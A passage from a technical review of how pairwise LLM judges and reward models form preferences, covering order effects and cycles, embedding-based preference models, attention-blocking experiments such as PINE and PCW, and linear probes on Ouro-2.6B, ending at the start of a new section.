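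These numbers mostly reflect order effects rather than cycles. Any pair whose verdict changes when the two responses are swapped needs at least one change. Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent in this way on 25.0% of pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 43.6%, which accounts for 6.54 of its 6.70. For the trained judge Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, order effects account for 6.60 of 6.64. Some cycles may still be hidden, because an inconsistent pair can be corrected in whichever direction removes a cycle.

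The study also reports almost identical averages across repeated runs, but this doesn't show that individual cycles repeat. An average over 650 questions would also be stable if the judge chose at random on every close pair.

In a more direct test of what the judge does, the researchers had it write one set of criteria per question and use that set for all 15 pairs. Inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1% and the number of required changes by 11.0%. The researchers infer that judges otherwise apply different criteria to different pairs, which they call situational preference. If so, those judges aren't computing one fixed score per response. But fixed criteria could also help a judge that scores each response separately, by making its scores less noisy, and the benefit was larger for order effects than for overall consistency.

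### When the same model rates and compares

Researchers can also ask a model to rate each response alone and then check whether its pairwise verdict favours the response with the higher rating. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, did this for about 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, two chatbot benchmarks. With ratings from 1 to 5, the ratings and verdicts conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o, 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

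A conflict here includes any case where only one method gives a tie. If a model's underlying ratings are 4.3 and 3.7, both round to 4, so a pairwise verdict for the first response counts as a conflict even though the underlying ratings also favor it. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by using a 100-point scale and averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Rounding therefore explains part of the disagreement, but much of it remains, including pairs where the pairwise method gives a tie.

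Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rate of transitivity violations depended heavily on how they treated ties. When they recorded a tie whenever the two orders disagreed, 11.7% of sets of four responses contained a violation. The rate per triple is much lower, since each set contains four triples. When they instead added up the probabilities from both orders, the rate per set fell to 2.8%. They traced most of the original violations to ties, as one would expect if the judge scored responses separately with an offset.

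*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that GPT-5-Chat's separate ratings agreed with its pairwise verdicts on 77.7% of pairs in the easier half and only 41.5% in the harder half. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so the figures below 50% probably reflect ties, which count as agreement only when both methods produce them. Ties are common in pointwise scoring. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analysed data in which GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of 480 responses.

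Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence in *The Comparative Trap*. They tested separate rating and direct comparison on the adversarial part of LLMBar. The human labels contain no ties, and the researchers weighted the ratings by their probabilities, so tied ratings should be very rare. GPT-4o-mini matched the human label on 78.1% of pairs when it rated each response alone and on 68.0% when it compared them, so the two methods must have led to different decisions on at least 10% of pairs. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the accuracies were 52.4% and 36.1%, so the decisions must have differed on at least 16%.

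These conflicts rule out a simple account in which a pairwise verdict is the difference between the model's pointwise ratings. The model could still score each response separately within the pairwise prompt. Because the instructions differ, it might give more weight to style when two responses are competing, but score each one independently of the other's content. A cycle is stronger evidence against separate scoring because all three verdicts come from the same prompt format.

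### How separate encodings can produce a cycle

A real cycle rules out a single score per response, but the judge may still encode each response separately. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, does this and can still have cyclic preferences.

The model reads the prompt and one response and converts its final hidden state into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version, each response gets two numbers. If response x has the embedding (x₁, x₂) and response y has (y₁, y₂), the log-odds in favour of x are

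x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

Swapping x and y reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the model has no position bias. For longer embeddings, the model applies the same formula to each successive pair of numbers and takes a weighted sum of the results, with weights that depend only on the prompt.

Place three responses on a circle of radius 1, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
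- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. For B against C, it gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (0.87)(−0.5) = 0.87, and for C against A it gives (−0.5)(0) − (−0.87)(1) = 0.87. On a circle of radius 1, the formula equals the sine of the angle from the first response to the second, and sin 120° is 0.87. Each response therefore has about a 70% chance of beating the next. The three log-odds add up to 2.6, but they would have to add up to zero if each response were scored separately.

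*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends the construction to n responses spaced evenly around the circle. With five responses, each beats the next two and loses to the other two. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which every embedding has length 1, so no response can dominate by having a longer vector.

Embeddings can also break the sum rule without a cycle. At angles of 0, 40 and 80 degrees, A beats B by 0.64 and B beats C by 0.64, but A beats C by 0.98 instead of the 1.29 the rule requires. Ordinary scores are a special case in which every response has the embedding (r, 1). The formula then reduces to r(x) − r(y), the score difference used in the Bradley–Terry model.

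*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also proves that embeddings of this kind can reproduce any table of preferences, as long as swapping two responses reverses the sign. For n responses, 2n numbers per response are always enough, so the 16 summaries of one SummEval article would need at most 32 numbers each. Order-averaged preferences among a fixed set of responses therefore can't refute separate encoding. The judge's behaviour could still make it more or less plausible. If embeddings with only a few numbers predicted the judge's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, separate encoding would be a good description of that behaviour, although the judge might not encode the responses separately inside.

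### Training a single score on cyclic preferences

A scalar reward model can't learn a cycle, however large it is. Suppose the labels say that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bradley–Terry training minimises

−log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − log σ(r(B) − r(C)) − log σ(r(C) − r(A)).

The three differences always add up to zero, so raising one means lowering at least one of the others. Because −log σ is convex, getting a label wrong by some margin raises the loss more than getting one right by the same margin lowers it. The total loss is therefore lowest when all three differences are zero, where it is 3 log 2, or 2.08. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would get two of the three labels right, but the third would bring the loss to 2.75.

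The best scalar reward model therefore gives all three responses the same score and assigns every label a probability of 50%. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Bradley–Terry reward models did about as well as random guessing on a dataset chosen for its cycles, while the General Preference Model was almost perfectly accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed full cycles on less than 3% of instructions, even for closely matched chatbots, so a scalar reward model would lose much less accuracy with a judge like that.

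### Judges that assess each response in writing

Some judges are prompted to write an assessment of each response before giving a verdict. Whether this is separate scoring depends on which responses are in the judge's context while it writes each assessment.

In PRePair, a method by Jeong and colleagues, the judge explains the qualities of each response in a separate run, without the other response in its input. The judge then compares the responses using a final prompt that contains both explanations. The researchers also tested a version with the same written format in which the judge sees both responses while writing each explanation.

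On the adversarial part of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini was correct on 78.1% of pairs when it assessed each response in a separate run and 68.7% when it assessed them with both in view. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 54.2% and 37.6%, and GPT-4o scored 86.2% with both methods. The assessments had the same layout in both methods, so the weaker judges' verdicts probably differed because the competing response influenced their assessments. PRePair still doesn't turn the judge into a separate scorer, because the final step can compare the responses in any way.

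A written assessment also doesn't always determine the verdict. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a pairwise judge had explained the strengths and weaknesses of both responses and then chosen the wrong one. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described the flaws of the response the judge chose.

Numerical scores have the same limitation. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested a format in which the judge sees both responses and writes a score from 1 to 9 for each. Like a written critique, each score can draw on both responses, and the judge can set the second score relative to the first. These scores are specific to the pair, like PairRM's, and subtracting them doesn't show how the judge produced them. A direct test would keep response A fixed, replace B with a better or worse response, and check whether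 A's score changes. If it does, the judge isn't scoring A separately.

Wang and colleagues also compared this format with asking directly for the better response, and tested both with and without a written explanation first. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the preferred response is known. These accuracies use the average of the judge's output distribution instead of its most probable answer.

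| Judge | Scores both responses, with explanation | Scores both responses, without | Names the better response, with explanation | Names the better response, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.1% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 70.5% | 70.8% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Prometheus-2-7B could write two informative scores immediately but did no better than chance when it had to name the better response immediately. If its verdict were the difference between two scores it had already computed, naming the better response should have been about as easy as writing the scores. But the model may be unable to express a preference as a label without writing something first, so the result doesn't show that it compares the responses from early on. GPT-4o, by contrast, was most accurate when it gave its verdict immediately, which leaves the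 judge no written text in which to assess the responses one at a time.

Explanations also make the log-odds less useful for the three-response test. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. The judge's explanation usually determines which letter it then writes, so the log-odds mainly show how decisive that explanation was. Researchers would have to sample many explanations for each pair to recover the judge's overall preference.

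This may explain an odd result in Xu and colleagues' study. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing increased the number of instructions with order-consistent preferences from 217 to 301 in the closest set, but also doubled full cycles from 23 to 47. The written reasoning might have led the judge to use different criteria for different pairs. It might also have turned slight preferences into firm verdicts that depended on the wording of one explanation, which would create more cycles even if the judge scored each response separately.

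## Changing which response can attend to which

Researchers who have a judge's weights can block attention between the two responses and see whether the verdicts change. In a decoder-only judge, the causal mask already stops the first response's tokens from attending to the second response, so researchers only need to block attention from the second response's tokens to the first.

If the judge scores or encodes each response separately, the second response's tokens take nothing useful from the first, so cutting attention from the second response to the first should not change the verdicts. Under one-sided comparison, the cut replaces s(y given x) with s(y), and verdicts should change wherever those two scores differ enough. Verdicts should also change under interleaved comparison, although the judge could recover some of the loss at positions after both responses, since those positions can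 still attend to everything.

If blocking attention between the two responses leaves the judge's verdicts intact, that would be good evidence that the judge didn't need to compare the responses while reading. If the verdicts get worse, the judge may have been using the comparison, or the block may have produced a kind of input that was absent from its training.

### Attention in both directions

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* has the most useful results for judges. Wang and colleagues tested blocking attention between the two responses as a baseline for their own method, PINE, which lets each response attend to the other.

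Wang and colleagues based PINE on their view that position bias comes from the causal mask and the position embedding. The usual embedding, RoPE, tends to favour nearby text. They argue that the mask tends to favour distant text, citing a test in which they varied the position of the one useful document among 20.

PINE changes both parts of attention, without any training:

1. It lets the two responses attend to each other. Within each response, tokens still attend only to earlier tokens.
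2. It renumbers the positions so that each response comes last from its own point of view. The tokens of x attend as if y had come before x, and the tokens of y attend as if x had come before y.
3. For each token after both responses, it gives the nearer positions to whichever response that token attends to more.

The third step measures attention without the position embedding. For a later token i and a response y, the importance is

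(1/|y|) Σ softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d),

where the sum runs over the tokens j in y, |y| is their number, q and k are the vectors that attention compares, and d is their length. Suppose a token gives 0.30 of its attention to a 200-token response and 0.20 to a 100-token response. The averages are 0.0015 and 0.0020 per token, so the shorter response gets the nearer positions. When Wang and colleagues tried the plain sum, the position bias turned into a length bias. PINE repeats this ordering for every later token, in every attention head and every layer.

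None of these steps uses the original order, so reordering the responses leaves the output unchanged. The proof covers reordering whole segments, with each response keeping its label, so it doesn't rule out a bias toward the response labeled A.

### PINE's accuracy as a judge

Wang and colleagues tested nine judges on RewardBench, which divides its pairs into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "both orders" columns average two published accuracies, one with the correct response first and one with it second.

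| Judge | Reasoning, both orders | Reasoning, shuffled | Reasoning, PINE | All categories, both orders | All categories, PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
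| Qwen-1.5-32B | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 74.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 81.5 | 82.9 |

Wang and colleagues measure PINE's gains against the shuffled order and report 8 to 10 points on reasoning in most cases. Judges should score close to the average of the two fixed orders when the order is shuffled at random, but four of them score below both, and the cause isn't clear. Measured against the two-order average, the mean gain on reasoning is about half as large, and Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing.

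The other categories changed less consistently. On safety, Llama-3-70B fell from 71.7%, averaged over the two response orders, to 67.7%. Wang and colleagues found that judges using PINE focused too much on helpfulness in safety prompts. Some also answered the user's question instead of comparing the responses, or gave the verdict in the wrong format.

PINE's gains on reasoning are weak evidence about how an unmodified judge works. They suggest that some judges do better when tokens in the first response can also attend to the second, which an ordinary causal mask prevents.

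### Accuracy with attention blocked

Wang and colleagues ran the blocked versions on two of the judges. The simplest version only stops the second response from attending to the first. Parallel Context Windows (PCW), an earlier method, makes the same cut and also gives both responses the same position numbers, so their order doesn't affect the judgment. The ordinary and simple-cut columns below are again averages over both orders.

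| Judge and category | Ordinary attention | Attention blocked | PCW | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 87.7 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, hard chat | 42.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 65.0 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 73.2 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B, chat | 81.3 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B, hard chat | 41.7 | 46.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
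| Qwen-1.5-7B, safety | 61.0 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B, reasoning | 58.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 63.0 |

The largest loss is Llama's on reasoning, from 73.2% to 55.2%. Six of the seven datasets in that category are about code. Two programs may differ in a single line, which the model could find by having the second program's tokens attend to the first. Both one-sided and interleaved comparison predict a loss here, but separate scoring doesn't.

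Llama still chose correctly on 81.0% of chat pairs, so it can reach most of those verdicts without this connection, though it might use the connection when it is available. It also wrote an explanation while able to attend to both responses, so the result doesn't show that it scored them separately.

Hard chat is the only category where blocking raised accuracy. It includes the adversarial pairs from LLMBar. Jeong and colleagues found that weaker judges did better on those pairs when they assessed each response in a separate run, and the improvement here could be the same effect. But both judges were below 50% on hard chat before blocking, and blocking moved every figure in the table towards 50%, which would also happen if it just made their verdicts noisier.

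The cut also changed position bias. On reasoning, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 43.7% when the correct response came first, but barely changed when it came second (66.0% to 66.7%). Llama therefore went from favouring the first response to favouring the second, which fits the idea that the mask favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text. Qwen, however, favoured the first response more strongly after the cut, with an accuracy of 60.7% when the correct response came first and 44.1% when it came second. Results from a single order therefore reflect both the loss of the comparison and a change in the offset b.

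### Damage from the edit itself

A task that needs little comparison can show how much damage blocking itself does. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions where only one of several passages contained the answer. The unmodified model answered 50–55% correctly with 10 passages. Set-Based Prompting, which also isolates the passages and gives them shared positions, scored 42.5% with 10 passages and 14.1% with 30. PCW scored about 12% with 10 passages and 2% with 30.

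On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, the ranking of the two methods reversed. PCW averaged 56.1% and Set-Based Prompting 31.6%, compared with 65.5% for the unmodified model. Two methods that block attention in much the same way can therefore give very different scores, for reasons that have little to do with how much the task needs comparison. A judge has only two responses to isolate, so its scores may drop less, but Llama's 18-point loss on reasoning can't be attributed to the loss of comparison alone.

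PINE does far less harm than blocking, but it isn't a fair control for the damage blocking does. Under PINE, each response's tokens attend to a layout like an ordinary prompt's, with the other response earlier and their own response last. Under blocking, the second response's tokens have a gap where several hundred earlier tokens should be. Yoon and colleagues argue that PINE also differs somewhat from what the model was trained on, because it renumbers positions for every token, head and layer. Their own method, RoToR, uses one fixed ordering of the segments, such as alphabetical order, for all later tokens. With only two responses, the response tokens themselves would attend exactly as they do in PINE. RoToR beat PINE on most of the passage tests but not on MMLU, and Yoon and colleagues didn't test it on judging.

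Training the model with restricted attention deals with the problem more directly. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) removed direct attention between answer options, numbered the token positions in every option from the same starting point, and then fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy of each version of Gemma 2B after fine-tuning on each benchmark, averaged over option orders.

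| Attention during fine-tuning and testing | PIQA | ARC | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal mask | 84.1 | 55.2 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Two-way attention, ordinary positions | 82.8 | 57.6 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| No direct attention between options, shared positions | 84.3 | 57.8 | 79.9 | 75.4 |

With some extra training, the version with blocked attention beat the ordinary one in 18 of 20 cases, across five base models and four benchmarks. This makes it more plausible that much of the loss in models without that training comes from unfamiliar input. PIQA is the benchmark closest to a pairwise judge's task because it has two options per question, though its options are much shorter than typical chatbot responses.

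However, the options in Set-LLM aren't fully independent. Its mask is two-way everywhere else, so the question's tokens can attend to option A in one layer and option B's tokens can attend to the question in the next, which lets information about A reach B. The reranker BlockRank, from *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (2025), prevents this. Its instruction tokens attend only within the instruction, each document attends to the instruction and itself, and only the query at the end can attend to every document. A judge with the same layout would encode each response independently of the other.

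No published study appears to have trained a response judge this way. Researchers could run an experiment with less computation by skipping the training, asking for an immediate verdict, and measuring L for each pair with and without the cut. Accuracy alone could miss the effect, since two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual pairs. As a control, researchers could insert an irrelevant passage before the second response and block attention to that passage instead. If blocking the first response changed L much more than blocking the irrelevant passage, the judge was probably using the content of the first response.

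### Order-invariant judges can still compare

PINE makes a judge's preference independent of response order by letting each response attend to all of the other. The preference can then take the same form as PairRM's, s(x given y) − s(y given x).

Suppose response A contains a mistake that the judge detects only when comparing A with C, which gets the same point right. A scores 1.0 when compared with B but 0.4 when compared with C, while B always scores 0.6 and C always scores 0.7. A beats B by 0.4, C beats B by 0.1 and C beats A by 0.3, whichever response comes first, so the swap sum is zero for every pair. But if the judge scored each response separately, the first two margins would mean that A beats C by 0.3.

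Independence doesn't guarantee invariance either, because of the offset b.

| Method | First response attends to second | Second response attends to first | Order-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal mask | No | Yes | No |
| Simple cut | No | No | No |
| PCW | No | No | Yes |
| PINE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even PCW makes only the encoding of the responses independent. Later tokens can still compare them in any way.

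The reranker in *Set-Encoder* (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model may not compare passages even when its attention allows it to. The reranker processes each passage in its own sequence, with a special token that gathers information about that passage. Tokens in every other sequence can attend to this token, and all sequences use the same position numbers, so the order of the passages has no effect.

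When Schlatt and colleagues trained this model to rank passages by relevance, the extra route did not clearly help. On two test collections, the model scored 0.727 and 0.735 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. A matching model that scored each passage alone got 0.733 and 0.727. Human assessors had judged each passage independently, so comparing passages was of little use for predicting their labels.

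They then trained both models to rank near-duplicates lower, which does require comparison. The Set-Encoder still scored 0.779 and 0.743, no better than the separate scorer's 0.785 and 0.753, on a measure that gives almost no credit for repeats. It beat the separate scorer, with 0.821 and 0.803, only after first learning to detect exact duplicates.

Likewise, a pairwise reward model might learn to compare responses only if doing so helps it predict its training labels. Annotators usually see both responses when they choose between them, so comparison could affect their labels in ways it doesn't affect relevance labels. But if separate scores predict the labels almost as well, training would do little to make the model use attention between the responses.

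## Reading preferences from responses encoded one at a time

Blocking attention gives a judge a kind of input that its training never included. Researchers can avoid this by running a model on each response separately, as ordinary text, and then training a probe on the encodings to predict which response people preferred. Any correct predictions then come from responses that were encoded separately.

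Kirin (2026) ran this experiment in *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* and concluded that models encode preference mostly as a relation between two responses. An erratum and a second revision, now titled *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, removed most of the evidence for that conclusion. In the corrected results, separate scores predict the preferences about as well as methods that use both responses.

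### The Ouro probes

Ouro-2.6B is a looped transformer. It passes its hidden states through the same block of layers four times, and each pass produces a vector of 2,048 numbers at every token. Kirin trained only the probes, not the model, so the results measure what the model's states already contain.

The preferences come from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose between two final replies to the same conversation. Ouro processed each conversation twice, once with each reply. Averaging its states over the last 384 tokens gave one vector h for each reply. Kirin used 32,000 pairs to train the probes and another 8,000 to test them.

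The relational probe receives the difference h(A) − h(B) and predicts which reply the annotators preferred. The single-response probe receives the vector for one reply and predicts whether the annotators chose or rejected it. It can also rank a pair by scoring each reply and picking the one with the higher score. The table shows accuracy in percent. The values in its ranking column are the relational probe's accuracy minus the published difference.

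| States used | Relational probe | Single-response probe, ranking pairs | Difference | Single-response probe, labelling replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | 61.5 | 60.8 | +0.7 | 54.9 |
| All four loops | 60.6 | 59.3 | +1.3 | 54.3 |

With 8,000 test pairs, the 95% interval is about 1.1 points either side of each pairwise accuracy, or 60.4–62.6% for the relational probe on the last loop and 59.7–61.9% for the single-response probe. A paired comparison is more precise because both probes were tested on the same pairs, but Kirin still could not distinguish the 0.7-point difference from zero. The baseline of always choosing the longer reply would be right on 52.9% of pairs.

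The single-response probe is better at ranking than at labelling because both replies share a conversation, which affects both scores. Suppose the probe labels any reply scoring above zero as preferred, and the preferred reply scores 1.3 and the rejected one 0.9. The probe labels both as preferred, so one label is wrong, but it ranks the pair correctly.

### Why Kirin first found a 63-point gap

In the first version, the relational probe scored 84.5% and the single-response probe scored 21.75%, well below chance. A larger network that read both responses, which Kirin called the evaluator, reached 95.2%. The best network that scored responses separately reached 65%. Kirin described the encoding of preference as "predominantly relational" and argued that it was not a property of individual responses.

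Both probe results came from leaks between the training and test data. For the relational probe, Kirin turned each pair into two rows, h(A) − h(B) and its negative, with opposite labels. The data was split by row, so one row could land in the training set and its negative in the test set. A linear probe that scores one row 0.7 must score its negative −0.7, so if it had memorised the first during training, it automatically got the second right.

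The train-test split instead pushed the single-response probe below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the training data included the other reply to the same conversation, with the opposite label. The probe had learned features specific to each conversation, so it tended to give the test reply the other reply's label. Keeping both replies on the same side of the split brought the probe back above chance.

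The evaluator's 95.2% accuracy was mostly due to position bias, because the test always put the preferred reply first. In the revision's rerun, its accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the order reversed. Its order-independent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if the evaluator favors the preferred reply on average over both orders, was 64.7%. Over five rounds of training, accuracy with the preferred reply first rose to 94.9% and then fell to 63.0%, while order-independent accuracy stayed between 63.7% and 65.3%. The apparent peak came from a change in the offset b.

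The erratum fixed the leaks and the order problem but understated the relational probe's accuracy, reporting 56.5%. It had cut off the ends of long texts, the only place where the two texts in a pair differ, which made the two inputs identical for 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The probe gave all 649 pairs a score of zero, and the scoring rule counted every zero as an error. Without those pairs, the probe's accuracy is 61.5%.

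The erratum still claimed a relational advantage of 2.3 points, but that figure compared one probe's accuracy at choosing between replies with the other's accuracy at labelling single replies. When both probes ranked the same pairs, the advantage was 1.0 point. The second revision reports an advantage of 0.7 points for the last loop and 1.3 points for all four loops, and no longer draws a conclusion about how models represent preference in general.

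### A linear probe on a difference is a pair of separate scores

Even a large advantage for the relational probe would not have shown that preference is relational. A linear probe multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds the results, so

w·(h(A) − h(B)) = w·h(A) − w·h(B).

For example, take vectors of three numbers:

- w = (2, −1, 0.5)
- h(A) = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4)
- h(B) = (0.3, 0.5, 0.8)

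The probe scores A and B separately as 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 and 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5, a difference of 0.7. It also gives the difference between the vectors, (0.3, −0.3, −0.4), a score of 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The relational probe therefore scores each response separately, with s(x) = w·h(x) and b = 0, so it cannot produce a cycle. Fitting it by logistic regression is the same as training a Bradley–Terry reward model with the language model's weights frozen.

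The two probes can produce the same rankings because both can use the same weights. They differ only in how training chooses those weights. The single-response probe has to separate preferred from rejected replies across all conversations with one threshold, and differences between conversations make this harder. Much of what the two texts share has already cancelled out in the relational probe's input. That could explain its 1.3-point advantage on all four loops without any interaction between the replies.

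A linear probe given both vectors, h(A) and h(B), can't detect an interaction between the responses. Its output is v·h(A) + w·h(B), so each response contributes the same amount whatever the other contains. To detect an interaction, a probe needs terms in which one response's contribution depends on the other, such as products of entries from the two vectors.

A's vector includes the numbers a₁ and a₂, and B's has b₁ and b₂ in the same positions. If a₁ is 0.5, the product a₁b₂ adds 0.4 to A's advantage when b₂ is 0.8 and nothing when b₂ is zero. Subtracting a₂b₁ from that product gives the General Preference Model's formula, a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. But vectors of 2,048 numbers allow about 2.1 million such terms, far more than 32,000 training pairs can determine without compression or some other restriction.

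### Networks that read both vectors

Kirin used two small nonlinear networks to test for interaction between the replies. One scores each reply separately, and the other reads both together. Both used the same 512 principal components, which are the directions in which Ouro's states vary most. The separate network was right on about 65% of pairs, roughly four percentage points better than the linear probes and level with the corrected evaluator. The network that read both replies was estimated to be slightly more accurate, but it was unclear from the main comparison whether this advantage was real. Neither of two secondary comparisons supported an advantage above one percentage point.

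Kirin fixed the data, the range of settings and the rule for declaring a winner before training either network, so the analysis is less likely to have been chosen to suit the result. However, the best settings were at the edge of that range, so other networks might extract more information. The inputs also limit what any network can compare, because averaging over hundreds of tokens may leave little evidence, for example, that the third sentence of one reply contradicts the first sentence of the other.

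If the network that takes both replies' encodings as input had clearly done better, that would have been evidence that one score per reply isn't enough. But Ouro still processed each reply alone, and the network would only be the function F that compares the two encodings, so the result wouldn't have counted against separate encoding.

Separate scoring can also achieve higher accuracies than 61% and 65% on these data. In the first version, Kirin gives 72–75% as the usual accuracy of reward models trained end to end on HH-RLHF. Standard reward models score each response alone, so most of their advantage over the probes must come from training the whole model, not from comparing responses. Kirin also puts disagreement between annotators at 25–30%. If that is right, direct comparison may have little left to add on this dataset.

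These results don't show how a pairwise judge reaches its verdict, because Ouro was given ordinary conversations with no second reply and no instruction to judge them. To connect such scores to a judge's verdicts, researchers could estimate s(A) and s(B) from separate runs of one open-weights judge, then measure how well s(A) − s(B) predicts that judge's log-odds, averaged over both response orders, on new pairs. If adding product terms between the two encodings clearly improved the prediction, one score per response would not adequately describe the judge. Otherwise, separate scores would describe its preferences well, though the judge might still compute them by comparing the responses.

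### Other probes on single responses

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained similar probes on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from AI feedback. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's final-token state from the chosen one's, so these probes also in effect score each response separately. They doubled their data by adding mirrored rows, the same method that caused leakage in Kirin's first version. This is safe only if both rows of a pair stay on the same side of the split.

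Sinha and colleagues found that DPO made the preferences harder for a linear probe to read from the states of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, but their average MT-Bench scores rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45 and from 7.35 to 7.39 respectively. How easily a probe can read preferences is therefore a poor guide to how well a model answers, and may be an equally poor guide to how it would judge.

A response's quality may be easier to read from a model's states when the model is asked to evaluate the response. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a small model one response with an evaluation prompt, then trains classifiers on the model's states to predict a stronger judge's scores. Even with models of about 1.7 billion parameters, the classifiers did much better than prompting on reasoning benchmarks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) trains probes at the position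 where the model would write its rating. Both methods show that a model can encode a useful assessment of a single response. But the first is trained only to reproduce scores for single responses, so it doesn't test whether those scores would predict the result of a direct comparison.

### Contrast pairs put both responses in one input

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, also train linear probes on differences between activations, but they subtract something else. They build each contrast pair in four steps:

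1. The prompt shows both texts, as Choice 1 and Choice 2, and asks which is better on some criterion.
2. The researchers add the beginning of an answer, which says that the better text is Choice.
3. They run the model once with "1" as the last token and once with "2". Everything before that token is identical.
4. They take the final-layer vector at the last token of each run, subtract the average vector for that token across the dataset, and then subtract one vector from the other.

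The supervised probe is a logistic regression that predicts human preferences from these differences. The unsupervised probe needs no labels and uses the direction in which the differences vary most.

As with the previous probes, a linear probe's output is one score minus another. But here the scores belong to two possible verdicts, "1" and "2", and each can depend on both texts, so the probes can't show whether the model assessed the texts separately. This is true of all the pairwise tasks in the study, which include chatbot answers, news summaries and story endings. For some ratings, Maiya and colleagues presented summaries and stories one at a time, but they obtained those ratings by prompting and trained no probes on them.

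On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.8 out of 1. Across six other datasets, the unsupervised probes matched human preferences better than the models' own answers did in every test case except Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The models' answers were already averaged over both response orders, so correcting a constant position bias doesn't fully explain the gain. Judges' activations can evidently contain preference information that is missing from their answers.

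The unsupervised direction also seems to generalize across tasks. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe fitted to news summaries reached an F1 of 0.99 at choosing the more sensible ending to a story, so the direction more plausibly represents whether the stated choice is right than how good a summary is.

The judge may not use that direction. Maiya and colleagues removed it from the last token's state after every layer, and the judges' F1 scores changed by between −0.01 and +0.03 in five models. They suggest that several directions may carry the same information, so removing one has little effect. They also suggest that the probes may detect whether the model agrees with an answer already written, which may be a different process from choosing one.

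On *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark of 95 text-evaluation settings, probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% accuracy on pairs, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or a GPT-5.4 judge without examples. The abstract doesn't specify whether Qwen read the two texts separately or together. If it read them separately, 78.1% would be a much stronger result for separate encoding than Ouro's 61%, but if it read them together, it may already have compared them, as with the contrast pairs.

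## Where a pairwise judge settles its verdict

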